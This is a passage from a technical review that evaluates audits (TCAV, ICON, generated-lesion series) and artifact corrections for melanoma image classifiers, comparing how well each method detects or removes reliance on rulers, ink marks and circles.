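A TCAV value of 0.5 means no consistent effect. Because TCAV counts only signs, a rise of 0.001 counts as much as a rise of 10. After the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 or EfficientNet-B0, only averaging and one linear layer remain, so the gradient is the same for every image and TCAV can only be 0 or 1. If the linear layer has weights (1, 0.01) and the artifact direction is (0, 1), their dot product is 0.01. TCAV is therefore 1, even though the artifact hardly affects the classifier's score.

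Some researchers instead train a linear probe to predict the artifact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the artifact, but the later layers may not use it.

Inserting an artifact into the image is a more direct test, because it shows whether the artifact changes the classifier's diagnosis. But a pasted ruler can hide part of the lesion, and it may not look like the rulers used in a clinic. Inserting the estimated artifact direction into the activations avoids both problems. However, projection is then mathematically guaranteed to succeed, as in Anders and colleagues' ISIC test, because it removes the same direction that was inserted.

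### Separating the artifact from the diagnosis

In an audit set where most pictures with a ruler show melanomas, a probe or an artifact direction can pick up melanoma instead of the ruler. ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, tries to prevent this by analyzing all the labels together. It needs a few hundred images that people have labeled for diagnosis and for each artifact, and it works as follows:

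1. It finds the weighted sum of labels and the weighted sum of activations that vary together most strongly.
2. It subtracts this pair from the data and looks for the next, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1 percent.
3. Within each pair, it fits the labels to the activations one at a time, starting with the label that has the largest weight. Each label gets credit only for variation that the earlier ones left unexplained.

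Suppose an activation *h* depends on melanoma (*m*) but not on a black circle around the picture (*c*), with *h* = 0.8*m* + noise and *h*, *m* and *c* each scaled to a variance of 1. If the circle and melanoma correlate at 0.9 in the audit images, the circle on its own seems to explain (0.8 × 0.9)² = 52 percent of the variation in *h*. ICON fits melanoma first, which explains 64 percent, and the circle then adds nothing.

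The same rule can hide real reliance on the artifact. If *h* = 0.5*m* + 0.3*c* + noise, the circle has more than half the weight of the diagnosis. The rule still counts melanoma first, which assigns it 59 percent of the variation and leaves the circle with 0.3² × (1 − 0.9²), or 1.7 percent. An ICON value near zero is therefore more convincing when the artifact and the diagnosis are only weakly correlated in the audit images.

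### ICON on ISIC 2019

To know how much a network relied on an artifact, Rane and colleagues created the reliance by inserting the black circle into some of the melanoma images. They first discarded 795 images in which such a circle occurred naturally. They then trained ten VGG-16 networks with the circle in 0 to 90 percent of the melanoma training images. The network trained at 0 percent could not have learned to use the circle. For the others, they measured reliance as the drop in balanced accuracy without the circle.

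They audited all ten on the same 2,459 test images, of which about 44 had a circle. The 18 labels were nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes. ICON's value for the circle rose with the known reliance, from about 0 to 43 percent of what the labels together explained in the network's output.

ICON also distinguished a network that only encodes the circle from one that uses it. Early layers contained information about the circle in both the clean network and the one trained at 40 percent, because the circle was in the pictures. That information faded in the clean network's later layers but persisted to the output of the network trained at 40 percent.

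The false-alarm tests simulated a move between clinics with different habits, although all the images came from ISIC 2019. In one test, Rane and colleagues audited the clean network across nine image sets, as the correlation between circle and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. In another, they audited the network trained at 40 percent for a timestamp that was absent from its training images. They added the timestamp to images with a circle, raising the correlation between the two from 0.32 to 0.95. The correct value was zero in both tests.

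| Audit | Share for the unlearned circle | Share for the unlearned timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | below 1% | below 1% |
| Linear probe | up to 12%, rising with the correlation | rises with the correlation |
| TCAV, classifier weights | high, with no steady trend | 0.5 to 11% |
| TCAV, difference in means | high, with no steady trend | about 9% |

These figures are shares of importance, and Rane and colleagues set no threshold for converting them into a false-alarm rate. If importance were split equally among the 18 labels, each would get 5.6 percent. With that as the threshold, all three competing methods gave false alarms in at least one test, and ICON gave none.

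The comparison may put TCAV at somewhat of a disadvantage. Rane and colleagues appear to have estimated the artifact directions from images of all diagnoses, whereas Anders and colleagues used images of a single diagnosis so that the direction would not point toward melanoma. That precaution might have reduced the false alarms for the circle, but not those for the timestamp, because the timestamp appeared with the circle even among the melanomas.

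The tests also do not show whether ICON misses weak reliance. When Rane and colleagues varied how much the network relied on an artifact, they used an audit set with a low correlation of 0.30. They used strongly correlated sets only to test artifacts that the network had never learned, and a method that under-reports reliance would pass those tests easily. In simulated images of shapes, where they could calculate the true importance of each label, ICON still misplaced 22 percent of the total importance in the last layer before the output, compared with 39 percent for the best competing method.

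In every hidden layer of the two networks compared in detail, at least about 80 percent of the variation had no linear relation to any of the 18 labels. Some of that variation could come from an artifact that nobody labeled. The ruler labels also miss most of the rulers in ISIC 2019, so an audit that uses them could underestimate how much a classifier relies on rulers.

### Generated lesions and classifiers with a known target

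Rahman and colleagues audit a classifier by altering one feature of a lesion and recording how the melanoma score changes. They generate the images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. They trained it on ISIC 2020 images, each paired with seven numbers for the features on a dermatologists' checklist, such as pigment network, blue-white veil and vascular structures. The numbers came from another network trained on expert labels from the teaching atlas.

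To make a series, they keep the starting noise and six of the numbers fixed and raise the seventh from 0 to 1. Ideally, the series shows the same lesion with more and more of one feature. About 80 percent of the first pictures had colors outside the range of nearly all real images. The average color of the starting noise largely determined the color of the finished picture, so adjusting that average reduced the share to between 7 and 13 percent.

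Adjusting one number also changed other features. As measured by a second labeling network, only four of the seven features responded most to their matching number. Raising the number for pigmentation increased the veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation itself by only 3.2. The pictures are also only 128 by 128 pixels.

To test whether the audit works despite this, Rahman and colleagues trained classifiers to detect one particular feature and used them as positive controls. An audit that fails to identify that feature would be unreliable for a melanoma classifier, because nobody knows which features that classifier uses. But success shows only that the audit can detect reliance on this feature, not whether it also reports reliance when there is none. The control classifier may also have learned something that merely accompanies the feature.

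The latter happened with the first control for blue-white veil. Rahman and colleagues had trained this classifier to separate the quarter of the images with the highest veil values from the quarter with the lowest. Hardly any image had a clear veil, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in vascular structures. The audit found that the classifier responded more to vascular structures, so it failed the rule they had set in advance. TCAV identified the veil, but only because its example images came from the same flawed labels.

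They then built better controls by matching images in pairs. One image in each pair had a high value for a feature and the other had a low value, but both had the same melanoma label and similar values for the other six features. They did this for the four features that the generator handled best. They built a second set of controls with labels from the second network to check that the result did not depend on the labels used to train the generator. This table gives the number of controls whose feature each audit identified.

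| Audit | Controls from the first labels | Controls from the second labels |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, their own version | 11 of 16 | not tested |
| TCAV, Captum software library | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Regression on real images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

The four controls for each feature learned from the same image pairs, so the 16 successes are closer to four independent ones. For regression structures (scar-like areas in a lesion), the second network's labels produced too few pairs to test. The statistical regression in the last row predicts each classifier's score from the second network's feature values. Its 12 successes are partly circular because the same values defined those controls. Pairing also removes most of the correlation between features, and that correlation is what makes such a regression unreliable for a real melanoma classifier.

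### Checking for false alarms with shuffled labels

Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which carry no information about melanoma. The audit still reported a statistically significant positive response in 13 percent of the tests on these classifiers. Under the rule for positive controls, four of these classifiers would have counted as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

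One such classifier fell under the 25 percent limit only because its scores hardly varied for any image. Its largest response was 2 percent of the typical melanoma classifier's, but 47 percent when each response was measured relative to its classifier's normal variation. Rahman and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how far the response to the target exceeds every other response, in units of that variation. By this measure, all the controls for pigment network and vascular structures stood out from the shuffled classifiers, as did seven of the eight for pigmentation, but the controls for regression structures did not.

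They then applied the audit to ordinary melanoma classifiers. Raising pigmentation increased the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 and all six trained on HAM10000. In the ISIC 2020 classifiers, the average increase was 3.12 in log-odds, which would raise a predicted probability of 10 percent to 72 percent. Part of the effect came from color, which changed along with pigmentation.

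None of the features was a ruler, patch or ink mark, and none of the classifiers had been corrected for artifacts. The pigmentation series could still help test corrections for side effects. If a classifier responds much less to pigmentation after a projection, the projection has probably removed evidence about the lesion.

### Five corrections on the same data, none of it skin

Delzer and Bender compared corrections on five image sets: colored squares, two sets of celebrity portraits, tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, and ovarian follicles. The misleading features included a watermark, the person's gender and the tint of one hospital's tissue images. They ran nine tests, using two versions of every set except the follicles. Eight of the tests had only 1,000 images for training and validation combined, and the smallest combination of class and misleading feature had as few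 as ten.

GroupDRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC also appear in the skin-lesion experiments. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set in which every combination of class and artifact is equally common. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender and others proposed in 2023, makes small changes to an image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the network responded to something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the new image to the training set with the original label.

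Delzer and Bender report accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and misleading feature, and accuracy for the worst combination. These percentages are their results averaged over the tests. The last two columns cover the three tests with tissue or follicles.

| Correction | Group average, all nine tests | Group average, medical tests | Worst group, medical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 67.7 | 33.1 |
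| DFR | 68.8 | 75.9 | 51.4 |
| GroupDRO | 71.3 | 77.6 | 65.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 78.7 | 63.4 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 79.3 | 49.6 |

Delzer and Bender rank CFKD first and RR-ClArC second. That order is clear over all nine tests, but on the medical images the five corrections are within 4 points of one another, and CFKD has the lowest accuracy for the worst group. CFKD also had an advantage because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, whereas a hospital would need a doctor to judge the generated images.

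RR-ClArC beat P-ClArC in eight of the nine tests when the labels for the misleading feature were correct, which agrees with Dreyer and colleagues' results, but in only two of five when the labels came from SpRAy, the heatmap clustering method. On one set of squares, RR-ClArC's accuracy still changed by 7 points even though SpRAy's labels were almost perfect. One likely reason is that the validation images included only two from each of the smallest groups, far too few for choosing settings.

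SpRAy failed most clearly. It produced usable labels in only five of the nine tests, and usually only after a person had drawn the clusters by hand. In one set of portraits, it marked 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six did. In one set of tissue images, it picked out pictures with a black bar and missed the tint that the network was using. These tests were harder than those in the original papers because they used smaller groups and features that vary by degree, so they don't refute the earlier results.

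These results don't establish how the corrections would rank for melanoma. Skin-lesion networks usually start from pretrained weights and learn from thousands of images, while the networks tested here started from random weights. Most artifacts in ISIC 2019 are also far less closely tied to a diagnosis.

### Which earlier results rest on sound tests

The best-supported results come from adding or removing an artifact on the same lesion. Rane and colleagues used a similar test as the reference measure of reliance for their audits. Such tests support the effect of cropping on the Heidelberg ink pictures and the gains from unlearning ink on the same lesions. They also support the recovery after an inserted circle and the gains from adding dark frames at random, though only for artifacts like those inserted. Smaller gains, such as the 3 points for pasted patches and rulers in *Reveal to Revise*,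 would be more convincing with a control comparable to the shuffled classifiers, such as pasting plain skin.

Trap sets also test what a network does, and they use real artifacts, so their results, including the gain from GroupDRO, are better evidence than a heatmap. But they compare different lesions, which may differ in more than the artifact. Yang and colleagues' claim that their edit nearly closed the gap between patched and unpatched images has the same weakness, because those two groups, like the groups in the first veil control, probably differed in other ways.

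Claims based on internal measures have little support. Examples are the lower importance of patches in heatmaps after CDEP, the two-thirds drop in patch relevance after RRR, and the near-total loss of directional response after RR-ClArC. Dreyer and colleagues avoided TCAV's problem with signs by measuring the size of the response, but the measured direction can still be wrong, and training had minimized that same response. Accuracy on images with the hidden pattern is better evidence for RR-ClArC because it did not depend on the estimated direction.

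Anders and colleagues reported a recovery for projection, but this result has the least support because they tested it with the same vector they used for the correction. TCAV passed the flawed veil control for a similar reason.

No one has yet used ICON or the generated-image audit to compare a skin-lesion classifier before and after an artifact correction. ICON needs only activations and labeled images, so it could make this comparison now, though the ruler labels would have to be more complete. The generated-image audit would first need a generator that can add rulers or ink without changing the lesion. It would also need positive-control classifiers trained to detect those artifacts on otherwise similar lesions.
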